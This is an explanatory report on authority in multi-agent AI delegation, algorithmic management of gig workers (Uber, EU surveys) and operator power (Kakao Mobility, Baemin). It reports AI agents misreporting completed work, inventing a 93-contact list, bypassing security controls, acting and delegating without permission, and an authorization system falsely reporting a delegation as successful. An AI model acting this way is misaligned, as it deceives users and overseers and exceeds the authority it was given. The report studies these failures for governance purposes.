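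All this assumes that every agent in the chain has a token. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, the ceiling on permissions doesn't bind a sub-agent created outside the framework. Other participants would refuse to deal with it, but it could still act inside its owner's systems. Participants may also use different kinds of token. *InterSAGE* (2026) compares its own format with several rivals, some of which don't narrow permissions across a whole chain of suppliers.

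### Withdrawing authority halfway through

A permission that is correct when granted can be wrong an hour later. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then realises the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its limit only at the start of the negotiation, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Inside one company, a manager could cancel the order. Because the seller here belongs to another organisation, the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

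Checking again before committing would have prevented this, but it requires a connection to whoever issued the permission. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) points out that some tokens are valuable because anyone can verify them offline, which also makes them hard to cancel immediately. Short expiry times are a compromise. With a ten-minute token, the driver could hold a cancelled permission for ten minutes at most, but his phone would need a signal every ten minutes to renew the token.

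Quick cancellation can also do harm. Bhatia and Neuman describe an assistant agent that pays a deposit on a flat. The letting agency's agent then demands the customer's full bank history and biometric ID. A security monitor correctly stops the process, but the customer loses the deposit. A person might have negotiated, or decided to hand over the data and keep the flat.

The same could happen to the woman in the van if the system cancels the transport firm's permissions while she is on the road, because the driver would no longer have authority to take her anywhere. Bhatia and Neuman would write the remedy into the token, since it may be the only part of the plan that reaches the next company. The token might require the driver to finish the trip or return to the ward, whichever is nearer. When a loss is irreversible, Bhatia and Neuman would let the user choose before the system stops.

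Like the DeepMind paper, theirs makes an argument but doesn't test it. They say nobody has settled which company would be legally required to carry out the remedy. They also suspect that easy recovery would tempt developers to weaken the checks that prevent mistakes, but they haven't measured this.

### What users report about delegation failures

Most evidence on how agents use the authority they receive comes from people supervising their own agents. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (October 2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, several of them devoted to coding tools. They looked for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user hadn't expected or wanted, rather than cases in which it lacked the ability. They drafted a list of failure types by hand, extended it with a language model's help and had the model classify every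 post.

The model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, which the researchers sorted into 23 types. On a sample of 95 posts that two people also labelled, the model was nearly always right when it reported a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures. The most common types were running on without making progress (15% of failures), ignoring an explicit instruction (13%), departing from the expected plan (12%) and claiming to have done something the agent hadn't done (10%).

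A liability firebreak works only if the agent recognises when to stop. Users reported 276 cases of agents taking consequential steps without asking, and only 81 of agents asking when they should have carried on. People may well complain more about agents that fail to ask, so the ratio is a poor measure of how often each problem happens. How often each type appeared on Reddit had almost no correlation with the share of people in the second part of the study who had experienced it.

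In that part, 73 experienced users each read and rated short scenarios for five types of failure. The types they rated as more serious tended to be those they expected to be harder to notice (the rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). The serious, hard-to-notice group included bypassing security controls, taking consequential steps without asking, delegating without permission and misreporting completed work.

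These ratings are expectations, and the study didn't test whether users would notice the failures. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice and less serious than people who thought it plausible but hadn't experienced it. Part of this difference arises because people can only report failures they noticed. This may also be why there were only 42 reports of unauthorised delegation on Reddit.

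*Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, uses the term "delegation regret" for cases in which users accept that the agent acted competently but wish it hadn't acted without explicit permission. A scheduling agent might cause the same reaction on the ward if it brought the woman's pick-up forward by an hour because a van was free.

The study applies only partly to a central allocator. Nearly half of the 73 participants were software engineers, and they could inspect what their agents had done. After one failure, a participant began checking every changed file instead of trusting the agent's summary. The woman in the van has delegated nothing herself and can't see any agent's records, so failures would probably be harder for her to notice than they were for the participants.

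### Results that are hard to score

In the DeepMind paper's sample report, B tells A that C has finished a subtask with a "quality score: 0.87". For a data-processing job, that might mean that 87% of the entries were correct, but for a care visit the score is B's opinion, and the two decimal places make it look more precise than it is.

Bhatia and Neuman argue that such judgements can't be relied on once they pass from one company to another. They discuss a different number, an agent's estimate of how well an action matches its user's wishes, but the problem is the same. The company that receives the score can trust it blindly, repeat the assessment or ask for the evidence behind it. For a care visit, that evidence would include what the carer saw and heard in the woman's home, which the agency may have no right to share. A bare score is therefore worse than none if the receiver takes it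 on trust, because it looks as if someone has checked it.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a procedure for settling disagreements over subjective tasks. The party doing the work puts down a deposit, and the task counts as successful unless the delegator challenges it within a set period and puts down a matching deposit. If software can't resolve the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides. In the allocator's case, the delegator is a health authority that wasn't present, and the woman who received the care has no right to challenge. If the carer was rough with her and she tells nobody, the agency gets its deposit back and a good record.

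### Signed reports and hidden subcontractors

Reid and colleagues note that a signed record commits a participant to its accuracy but does not prove that the action took place. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a working system that reported a successful delegation even though the step that should have set the limits had failed. Users carried on, believing the limits applied.

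False records can also mislead other agents. Reid and colleagues recount how OpenAI's o3 model, organising an event with three other agents in 2025, invented a list of 93 contacts. Claude Sonnet then created an empty file with a matching name. The agents took the file as evidence that the list existed and spent four days searching for it, even though people kept telling them that it didn't. A valid signature on the file would not have shown that the list was real.

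Signatures are better at exposing forged links in a chain. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) compares records that only the receiving company signs with records that both companies sign. A thief who steals a subcontractor's key can falsely claim that the transport firm hired him if only the subcontractor has to sign, but not if the firm must sign too. Combining such evidence over a whole chain is still difficult, and *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) lists it as an open problem for systems that use secure hardware to prove which software ran.

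Two signatures don't help when both companies want to keep their arrangement secret. The transport firm might pass some trips to a cheaper company and not want to name it in the report, because the allocator could offer that company the work directly next time. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a supplier may want to hide its own suppliers, and would have the customer rely on the signed report instead. But an allocator that doesn't know who is driving can't check the driver's licence or find out whether the van has a wheelchair lift. It also can't see when three apparently separate firms use the same subcontractor and would all fail if that subcontractor did. A trusted outside body could keep the names confidential while checking the licences and counting how many firms depend on each subcontractor.

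### The cost of checking

Checking permissions takes almost no computing time. In *Bounded Agents*, 99% of checks took less than a quarter of a millisecond, not counting network delays. At that speed, checking all four handovers for 12,000 tasks a day would take about 12 seconds of computing. Checking the work itself takes far longer. If people spent five minutes on each task, they would need 1,000 hours a day, or 125 eight-hour shifts.

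Cryptographic proofs can replace some of this work by showing that a program ran correctly without revealing its data, but they can't show that the woman is indoors. They also add delay and computing costs, and Tomašev and colleagues worry that careful checking will become a luxury that poorer users can't afford.

An operator that can afford to check work may still stop abruptly after a small change in the failure rate. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who can do a task, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. A small change in ability can change which option the worker chooses. An allocator's operator might face a similar threshold. Suppose it handles 12,000 tasks a day, a check costs €4 and catches every failure in time, and an uncaught failure costs the operator €200. Checking saves money only if more than 2% of tasks fail. At a failure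 rate of 2.1%, the operator checks everything and catches 252 failures a day. If its contractors improve slightly and the rate falls to 1.9%, it stops checking, and 228 failures a day reach customers.

The framework sets a safety floor, under which certain kinds of task require checks that no participant may skip to save money. In this example, the floor would cost the operator €48,000 a day and prevent losses of €45,600, so a profit-minded operator wouldn't adopt it voluntarily unless the €200 also included what a failure costs the patient.

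## How the system directs and scores workers

Checking finished work also produces a record of the worker. When the driver confirms that the woman got indoors, his report protects her and counts in his favour. If the system uses such reports to decide who gets the next trip, it is managing the driver, even though another company pays his wages.

A system that allocates work also manages workers when it scores their work and uses the scores to decide what they get next. It offers a driver a trip and gives him a few seconds to accept. While he works, his phone records his location and how long he spends at each door. Software then combines this data with the passenger's rating into a score. The score affects how many trips he gets next week and his pay, for example through a bonus for drivers above a certain level. If it drops low enough, the system suspends his account. A human dispatcher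 does much the same, but she may remember that he was late on Tuesday because a hospital ward hadn't finished the discharge papers, whereas an automatic score can allow for that only if the record has a field for the reason.

### How a low score prevents its own repair

Suppose a system averages each driver's last 50 ratings. It offers nine trips a day to drivers who average at least 4.6 out of 5, and three a day to everyone else. One day, a firm sends a driver out in a van with a broken heater, and six passengers give him one star. All his other ratings are fives, so his average drops to 4.52. He needs 45 more trips with perfect ratings before the first of the six bad ratings drops out of the last 50 and his average returns to 4.6. At three trips a day, that takes 15 working days instead of the five it would take at nine a day, and he is offered 90 fewer trips over those 15 days.

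If drivers below 4.6 got no trips, his score would never change, because he would have no passengers to rate him. The operator wouldn't discover its mistake either. Its figures might even seem to justify the threshold, since drivers below it complete so few trips.

Ratings could expire after a few weeks instead of after 50 trips, so that drivers with little work don't keep old ratings longer than busy drivers do. The operator could also guarantee every driver a minimum number of offers, or remove ratings that reflect the van rather than the driver. Each of these changes would sometimes send passengers a driver who deserved his low score, so the operator might start low-scoring drivers on trips where little can go wrong.

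### Uber's pay and pricing in Britain

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analyses more than 1.5 million trips that 258 Uber drivers in the United Kingdom made between 2016 and 2024. Uber used to charge passengers by time and distance and keep a fixed share of the fare, first 20% and later 25%. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and in the rest of the country by that summer. The passenger's price and the driver's pay now vary separately from trip to trip, depending on the place, the time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose. Uber's chief executive told investors in 2024 that the focus was "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on how drivers behave.

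Drivers could no longer see what passengers had paid, and Uber barred them from asking. The researchers got around this with data protection law, which lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds on them. The drivers authorised Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, to make the requests. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver. No identifier linked trips to payments, so the researchers matched them by timestamp. They also met 15 drivers, whose concerns helped shape the analysis.

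The study measured hourly pay in two ways because Uber and the courts disagree about what counts as work. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld an employment tribunal's view that drivers are working whenever they are logged in and available for a trip. Uber pays only for time with a passenger or on the way to one. From 2020 to 2024, drivers earned an average of £29.46 an hour by Uber's definition and £15.98 by the tribunal's, before paying for fuel, insurance and maintenance.

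| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, counting waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour, not counting waiting | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's surplus per driver hour on a trip | £8.47 | £11.70 |

After inflation, drivers' hourly pay was 14% lower in the year after the change than in the year before if waiting counts as work, but only 3% lower if it doesn't. Most of the loss therefore came from more time spent waiting. The ratio of the two hourly rates implies that drivers spent about 36 minutes of each logged-in hour on paid work before the change and 32 minutes after it. In most months since 2023, they spent more time waiting for a trip than driving passengers.

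Extra waiting by drivers costs Uber almost nothing and gets passengers a car sooner. As one driver put it, "They have no cost, but we have cost". An allocator would produce the same result if its objective function counted customers' delay but not workers' idle time. Gig workers in several countries told Human Rights Watch that they spent 30% to 50% of their working hours waiting for orders without pay. Human Rights Watch also cites a 2026 survey of more than 1,000 couriers in Paris and Bordeaux, who worked an average of 63 hours a week and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses.

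Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25%, yet its surplus, the money left from fares after paying drivers, rose by 38% per hour. This can happen when Uber takes a larger share of higher fares. For example, if one passenger pays £10 and another pays £40, a flat 25% share gives Uber £12.50. If Uber instead takes 10% of the cheaper fare and 40% of the more expensive one, its average share per trip is still 25%, but it keeps £17. Binns and colleagues found in the real data that as fares rose, Uber's share increased and drivers earned less per minute. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

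The 38% probably overstates the effect of dynamic pricing. The "before" surplus figure covers January 2020 to February 2022, which includes the pandemic and a year in which Uber still took 20%. The researchers had no usable fares for the following year, because Uber had changed what the fare field in its files contained.

Of the 114 drivers with records from both the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The two groups worked similar hours and had similar experience. Those who did at least as well as before accepted slightly more of the trips Uber offered. Some drivers suspected that refusing trips led to fewer offers. One described wondering, after a quiet spell, "is it because I just rejected two just now?" The study can't confirm that Uber's system works this way, but a driver who believes it does has a reason to take badly paid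 trips.

Drivers also complained that they could no longer tell which trips were worth taking. To test this, the researchers trained models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 variables. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 data predicted 2022 pay well, with an R² of 0.84. A model trained on 2022 data had an R² of −54 for 2023, but one trained on 2023 data had an R² of 0.89 for 2024. What drivers had learned over the years apparently became much less useful in 2023, though they could learn the new pattern as long as Uber didn't change it again.

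### What the Uber study can establish

The 258 drivers were volunteers from a workforce of about 100,000. People who ask a campaigning organisation for their data may well have had more trouble with Uber than most drivers, and the sample was somewhat younger than the private-hire trade as a whole. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers changed during the study. The study therefore can't show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay or the longer waits. The finding that Uber's share now varies from trip to trip is firmer, because it follows from the new pricing.

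According to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, Uber called some of the claims "totally false" and didn't recognise the figures. It said that drivers see their potential earnings before they accept a trip, and that its average share over a week had been stable for several years. The study's mean of 25% supports Uber's claim of a stable share. The University of Oxford (2025) used the median when it announced that the commission had risen to 29%.

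Uber has also denied taking a larger share of higher fares, as The Guardian reported. Drivers can't check this from the weekly summaries Uber gives them, because a weekly average hides the differences between trips.

### Uber's share of fares in Colorado

*FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025) studied Uber's share of fares in the United States using a tool developed with a Colorado drivers' union. Drivers connected their Uber accounts through Argyle, a company that retrieves payroll data, and the tool collected their trip records. The union recruited 45 drivers, who contributed records of 76,625 rides from 2017 to 2024. Uber's share averaged 30%, peaking at about 44% in 2021–22 and falling to about 24% in 2024.

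Uber seems to have introduced algorithmic driver pay in many American cities in early 2022, although the researchers couldn't date the change precisely. If that timing is right, Uber's share in Colorado fell for about two years afterwards, whereas its median share in Britain rose after algorithmic pricing began. Algorithmic pricing lets a platform change its share in either direction without announcing a new rate.

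The two studies aren't directly comparable. Calacci and colleagues left out rides that lost Uber money, which raises their average, while the British study included them. Calacci and colleagues also didn't measure hourly pay, so their data can't show whether drivers were waiting longer.

Their results give mixed support to the British finding about expensive trips. Uber's most common share was 39% during surge pricing, when high demand pushes up fares, and 27% at other times. Its average share, however, was 31% on surge rides and 30% overall. Airport rides cost more than twice as much as the average ride, yet Uber took an average of 29% of the fare.

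Before seeing their results, the drivers guessed that Uber was taking 55% of their fares. The actual figure was 33%, still well above the 21% they thought fair. Secrecy about fares may have hurt Uber's reputation with its drivers more than the real figures would have.

### Algorithmic management in ordinary workplaces

Most workers under algorithmic management have an employer and regular hours, so ride-hailing may be a poor guide to their experience. EPRS (2025), a study from the European Parliament's research service, lists European estimates of how common algorithmic management is, ranging from 14.5% of firms to 51.3% of workers. The surveys behind these estimates differ in both their respondents and their questions.

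The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% said their firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The share averaged 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and was 40% in Japan. The survey counted 15 kinds of tool, including software that only records working time, so a firm that used nothing but electronic timesheets would count.

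Managers, whom the software does not rank, generally liked the tools. Sixty per cent said the tools had improved their decisions by giving them more information, greater speed and more freedom to decide for themselves. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), the fuller paper on the survey, adds that managers often reported higher job satisfaction.

Nearly two-thirds of the managers who used the tools had at least one concern about them. The most common, at 28%, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision. Similar shares said they couldn't follow the software's logic or worried about workers' health.

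The largest source on the workers' side is a telephone survey of 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. For each of eight tasks that managers normally do, interviewers asked whether software did it with little or no human input.

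| Workers for whom software... | EU | Finland | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| sets shifts | 24% | 28% | 32% |
| assigns tasks | 21% | 35% | 30% |
| awards points or prizes for performance | 13% | 8% | 21% |
| ranks them against colleagues | 12% | 7% | 12% |
| gives instructions they must follow | 10% | 4% | 13% |
| can cancel shifts after a low score | 7% | 1% | 16% |
| sets the pace of work | 5% | 2% | 7% |
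| uses customer ratings to assign work | 4% | 2% | 6% |

Finnish workers were more likely than Spanish workers to get tasks from software, but far less likely to be at risk of losing shifts because of a score. An employer can evidently use software to assign tasks without cutting shifts based on scores. A central allocator could do the same. It needs data on who is free and qualified, but it doesn't have to give a driver less work because of his average rating.

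Across the EU, the links between these practices and working conditions were very weak. Software that directs work had a correlation of 0.03 with stress and 0.07 with night work, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But these averages combine software that plans office shifts with devices that time every delivery. Workers whose employers both tracked their location and directed their work by software, about 7% of the total, had more stress and less autonomy, as did the 2% under every main type of monitoring and algorithmic management.

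The drivers and visiting carers in the regional example would probably be in the 7%. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), a shorter brief on the same survey, reports that software directed workers most in transport, and often in health care too.

A later analysis, *Algorithmic management and working conditions in Europe* (Mariscal De Gante Martin and Villani, 2026), found clearer associations by looking at each practice separately. It linked algorithmic management to less autonomy, fewer chances to take breaks and more stress. The links were strongest when software controlled how people did their tasks and how fast, and workers exposed to several practices tended to fare worse. In FEPS's *Computer in command* (2024), a survey of more than 6,000 people in four countries, Nordic union members described similar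 problems and also worried more about keeping their jobs. These findings don't prove that the software caused the problems, since firms may introduce it in jobs that were already hard.

Monitoring is heavier among people who do professional work remotely through online platforms. In a European survey described in WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026), three-quarters of participants reported constant time tracking and half said the platform monitored their screens. A central allocator that sent work to home-based staff could use the same tools.

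### When several employers share one allocator

A driver who moves from one ride-hailing company to another normally can't take his ratings with him. A central allocator could keep a single record for each worker, whichever firm employs them. A good carer could then change agencies without having to prove herself again, which would put her in a stronger position to ask for a raise. An agency could also find out that another had dismissed an applicant for treating clients roughly.

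The same record could trap the driver with the broken heater. If he leaves for a firm with better vans, his 4.52 goes with him, and the new firm gets fewer trips whenever it puts him on shift, so it has a reason not to hire him. He used to be able to escape an unfair assessment by changing employers, but now every firm in the network sees the same number. A fairer record would at least keep the firm, the vehicle and the passenger's complaint alongside each rating. The new firm could then see that six of his bad ratings came from one day and one van.

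Such records wouldn't need much new technology. The service that Calacci and colleagues used can already retrieve a driver's ratings and pay history from a platform if the driver logs in and agrees. A central allocator would have the data itself, so the driver wouldn't need to log in.

The closest evidence on shared scores comes from hiring. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Manager in the Machine* (2026) describes a Stanford study of four million job applications that one company's algorithm screened for 156 employers. The study reportedly found racial disparities and a 10% "systemic rejection rate", apparently the share of applicants rejected by every employer they applied to. The company's own audits found no bias because they pooled the results. This account is second-hand, and hiring decisions are much rarer than task assignments. Still, it shows how one scoring method can exclude the same person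 from many workplaces at once.

Sharing an allocator also divides control over working conditions. The transport firm sets the driver's wage and supplies the van. The allocator sets the number of trips and the deadlines, and the hospital affects how long he waits at the ward. If he never has time for lunch, the firm can truthfully blame the allocator's schedule, and the allocator's operator can truthfully reply that it gave the trips to the firm and never told the firm to skip his break.

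Pay can change in the same indirect way. Suppose the firm gets €60 for a trip and spends €30 on the driver and €24 on the van and overheads, leaving €6. If the allocator lowers the price to €54, the firm's profit disappears. The firm will probably cut the driver's pay or fit in more trips, so the lower price can affect a driver the operator has never employed.

Waiting time is even harder to assign. A carer might be available to two agencies from eight until four, work three hours for the first and two for the second, and wait for the other three. If waiting counts as work, as British courts ruled it did for Uber drivers, each agency can argue that she was waiting for the other. They could split the cost in proportion to the hours she worked, so that the first pays for 1.8 hours of waiting and the second for 1.2. But the operator, not the agencies, decides how many carers are on call and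 how closely visits are scheduled. If it had to pay for waiting time, it would have a reason to keep fewer people waiting.

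## How control concentrates in the operator

When a schedule leaves a driver without a lunch break, only the operator can change it. The operator's power over the firms in the network can also grow without anyone deciding that it should.

Most of the ways control can concentrate in an operator have come up in disputes over Kakao Mobility, which runs South Korea's dominant taxi app, Kakao T. The app's general-call service, launched in 2015, connects passengers with any taxi. In 2019 the company added a franchise, Kakao T Blue, so it now allocates rides among taxis while earning money from some of them. Korea's contribution to the OECD's *Monopolisation, Moat Building and Entrenchment Strategies* (2024) treats general calls and franchise calls as separate markets. In 2022 Kakao T had 96% of general calls. Most of the evidence comes from the competition regulator, the Korea Fair Trade Commission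 (KFTC), whose main findings Kakao has contested in court.

### Choosing what counts as a good match

An operator can send more work to one group of suppliers without naming that group by scoring everyone on something it does well. Kakao T scored taxi drivers partly on how often they accepted calls. The Asia Business Daily reported that the KFTC argued this inevitably gave franchise drivers more calls, while Kakao said it chose the criterion to find passengers a taxi faster.

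Suppose franchise drivers accept 90% of calls because their contract discourages refusals, and independent drivers accept 40% because they turn down short trips. A call then needs an average of 1.1 offers to find a franchise driver and 2.5 to find an independent one. Trying franchise drivers first would save passengers time and give the franchise most of the work, and the code would look the same whichever of these the company wanted.

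The KFTC also accused Kakao of changing the algorithm secretly. Kakao replied that changing an algorithm without notice doesn't prove any particular intent, and that the algorithm is a trade secret, according to The Asia Business Daily's report on the company's planned lawsuit. A driver might therefore learn of a change only when his income fell. In the earlier three-task example, A lost all its work when one weight changed.

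Ratings can serve the same purpose. According to The Korea Times' *FTC initiates consent resolution process for chauffeur service providers* (2026), the KFTC alleges that Kakao and its competitor T Map Mobility used driver ratings to impose what amounted to sales targets in their designated-driver services. Kakao has offered to abolish the ratings and ease the dispatch restrictions on drivers who cancel trips. If the KFTC accepts the companies' proposals, it will close the case without deciding whether they broke the law.

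### Seeing everyone's data

An allocator needs data on each organisation's prices, capacity and location. An operator with its own transport firm could use the same data to decide where to compete. In the three-task example, the lowest prices were €100, €100 and €130. Suppose the operator's firm could do any of the tasks at a cost of €105. Having seen the other prices, it would ignore the first two tasks and offer to do the third for €129, making €24. An outsider with the same costs might bid €115 to be safe and make only €10.

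Kakao asked competitors for data of this kind. According to the KFTC in The Asia Business Daily's *'Call Blocking' Abuse*, Kakao told four other taxi franchises either to pay commission on the general calls their drivers took or to share driver and trip data in real time. Two of them, Banban and Macaron, agreed to share data. MLex's *Kakao Mobility indicted in South Korea over alleged taxi call-blocking scheme* (2026) reports that prosecutors say Kakao wanted departure and route information.

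Kakao told Bizhankook that drivers from other franchises were accepting general calls and then cancelling them when a franchise call came in. It said it wanted the data to prevent such overlaps and that it never used the data elsewhere in its business. The problem may well have been real, but a signal showing whether each taxi was free might have solved most of it without revealing any routes.

### Favouring affiliated suppliers

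Economists call it self-preferencing when a company favours its own business in a marketplace it runs. In February 2023 the Korea Fair Trade Commission fined Kakao 27.1 billion won for this. Chambers' *Antitrust Litigation 2025* (2025) summarises the decision, which found that Kakao's taxi app gave priority to Kakao T Blue taxis and sent the less profitable trips of under a kilometre to other drivers. The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Mobility's 'Secret Preferential Treatment'* describes the feared cycle, in which Kakao's strength in general calls built up its franchise, which then weakened competition for general calls.

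The Seoul High Court cancelled the fine in May 2025, finding it hard to conclude that Kakao had discriminated. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Seoul High Court Cancels 27.1 Billion Won Fine Against Kakao Mobility*, the company said it had used acceptance rates since before it had a franchise. Lee's (2025) *Kakao Mobility faces South Korea Supreme Court appeal over self-preferencing ruling* reported that the KFTC appealed to the Supreme Court. Prosecutors dropped the matter because they couldn't establish criminal liability.

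The case is therefore more useful for showing how hard self-preferencing is to prove than as a proven example of it. Equal treatment can mean applying one rule to everybody or avoiding rules that favour the operator's own side. Hiding each taxi's franchise from the software would satisfy the first definition but not necessarily the second, because acceptance rates can reveal much the same information.

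Food delivery is a clearer example. The app Baemin lets restaurants deliver orders themselves or use its own delivery service. The Korea Fair Trade Commission says Baemin made the self-delivery option less visible and displayed estimated times in a way that made self-delivery look slower, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Baemin, Coupang face $463 million in fines*. Baemin's revenue was 28% of an order's value when it handled delivery and 7.8% when the restaurant did, although part of the difference presumably pays the couriers.

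### Making it costly to leave

The taxi franchises Uber Taxi and Tada refused Kakao's terms. According to prosecutors, Kakao then suspended general calls and other functions for 14,042 driver accounts at one company and 1,095 at another. KED Global reported that, according to the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC), the threat of suspension worked because other franchises depended on Kakao T for general calls. Drivers could leave their franchise more easily than they could give up those calls.

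Prosecutors say that many drivers switched to Kakao, and that its share of franchise calls rose from 55% in March 2021 to 79% in December 2022 (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Kakao Mobility, key execs indicted for fair trade violations*, 2026). The blocking probably doesn't account for all of Kakao's growth. The KFTC dates the blocking from May 2021, but by its figures Kakao's franchise share had already risen from 14% in 2019 to 51% in 2020.

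Agreeing to Kakao's terms didn't save the smaller franchises either. The KFTC says Banban and Macaron left the market or were effectively pushed out, as was Tada. The Asia Business Daily's *'Call Blocking' Abuse Kakao Mobility Fine Reduced* reports that the KFTC cut the fine from a provisional 72.4 billion won to 15.1 billion after recalculating the company's revenue. Prosecutors indicted Kakao and three of its executives in January 2026. Kakao denies the charges and says it was trying to protect service quality and prevent free-riding.

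An operator can also weaken the incentive to leave. The KFTC found that Baemin and its competitor Coupang Eats pressed restaurants to offer them terms at least as good as those on any other app. Suppose a new app charges restaurants less, and a restaurant wants to cut its menu prices there to attract customers. It would have to make the same cut on the big apps, where it still pays the full commission, so it leaves its prices alone and the new app can't attract customers with lower prices. Coupang enforced its terms through a membership scheme whose benefits customers could use only at approved restaurants. The share of its restaurants that were approved rose from 13% to 94% in just over two years. The fines in this case are still provisional.

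Common technical standards would make switching easier. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after shared protocols so that agents don't end up in incompatible vendor systems. With such protocols, a transport firm could connect to a second allocator without rebuilding its software. But Kakao's competitors already had working apps and were short of passengers, which no protocol could have supplied.

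### Outlasting the skills to manage without it

Before a hospital starts using an allocator, its transport staff know which firms answer the phone at night and which drivers can manage a narrow staircase. Once the allocator takes over their work, the hospital has no reason to train replacements for staff who retire. After ten years, the hospital may still have the right to stop using the allocator, but it may have no one left who knows how to arrange a night's transport.

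This mechanism has much weaker support than the others because it rests on arguments rather than cases. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to replace it. The skill can then decline before the software is good enough to take over. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) further argues that people who have lost the ability to do a job can no longer challenge the system that does it. The paper proposes this causal chain but does not measure any of its links.

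### Why supplier market shares miss the operator

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage market shares. If three suppliers do 40%, 35% and 25% of an allocator's tasks, the index is 40² + 35² + 25² = 3,450. That is close to the 3,333 for three equal suppliers and far below the 10,000 for a monopoly, even though a single operator decides which supplier gets each task.

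If the operator changed a weight and the first and third suppliers swapped shares, the index would still be 3,450, even though one firm would have lost over a third of its work. If the operator split the work equally among 20 suppliers, the index would fall to 500, and each would have less bargaining power.

The index is more useful when applied to the market for allocation instead of the market for rides. Kakao's 96% share of general calls would alone put the score above 9,200. But market share still doesn't show whether participants could leave. An operator that allocates every task in a region has little hold over firms that could replace it within a day, while one that allocates a tenth of the tasks may be able to ruin a firm that has no other customers.

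### Measuring dependence directly

It would be more useful to ask each participant how much of its income comes through the allocator, and how long it would take to replace. Here are invented answers from the three suppliers:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Share of its income from the allocator | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Time needed to replace that income | 20 weeks | 8 weeks | 1 week |
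| Time its savings would last meanwhile | 4 weeks | 10 weeks | 1 year |

B and C can threaten to leave, but A would run out of money 16 weeks before it had replaced the work. If the operator wanted route data or a lower price, it would get the best terms from A. The average share of income, 50%, is accurate for B but doesn't show A's problem, so a regulator would need separate figures for A, B and C.

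Another measure is who can change the weights. A regulator could record whose agreement a change requires, how much notice participants get and whether any of them can block it. An engineer who can change a weight overnight has more power than one who has to give a committee 30 days' notice. But a committee that has never refused a change may be a formality, so the regulator would need to check its voting record as well as its rules.

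The last measure is how much work would continue without the allocator. A model in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) suggests a way to define it. The paper considers a person who takes advice from an AI system and measures disempowerment at time t as

Dis(t) = V_alone(x₀) − E[V_beh(t)].

The baseline, V_alone(x₀), is what the person could have achieved at the start without the system. E[V_beh(t)] is the expected value of continuing on the current course, judged by the person's original goals. Because the baseline is fixed, the measure doesn't shrink as the person forgets how to cope alone.

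An allocator could have a fixed baseline too. Suppose telephone desks placed 8,000 tasks a day before the allocator was introduced. On a practice day without it one year later, they place 7,200, and after five years they place 2,400. That is 20% of the 12,000 tasks the allocator now handles, which is the figure someone needs when deciding whether to switch it off tomorrow. Some of that shortfall comes from growth in demand, so someone asking whether dependence has grown needs to compare the 2,400 with the original 8,000, which shows that 30% of the old ability is left.

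### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, January 2025) applies a similar worry to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well both because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't function without human work and thought. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them fairly content even between elections.

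If AI can do the work more cheaply, the second kind of influence disappears and the first weakens, because strikes and boycotts become less effective. Firms that keep people involved lose business to firms that don't. The richer firms can then press governments for rules that suit them, so the loss of influence in one system spreads to others. This can happen without any AI seeking power. In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable but decide less and less. In the worse one, they can't afford land, energy or food.

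Under the regional allocator, strikes by dispatchers would lose their influence long before strikes by carers did. Once software did the dispatchers' job, the operator could ignore a strike by them, but a strike by carers would still leave older people without the help they need to get out of bed.

Kulveit and colleagues draw mostly on evidence about the past and present. Labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. They also cite historical work linking states' need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers to the spread of schooling and political rights. This is decent evidence that people have influence partly because institutions need them.

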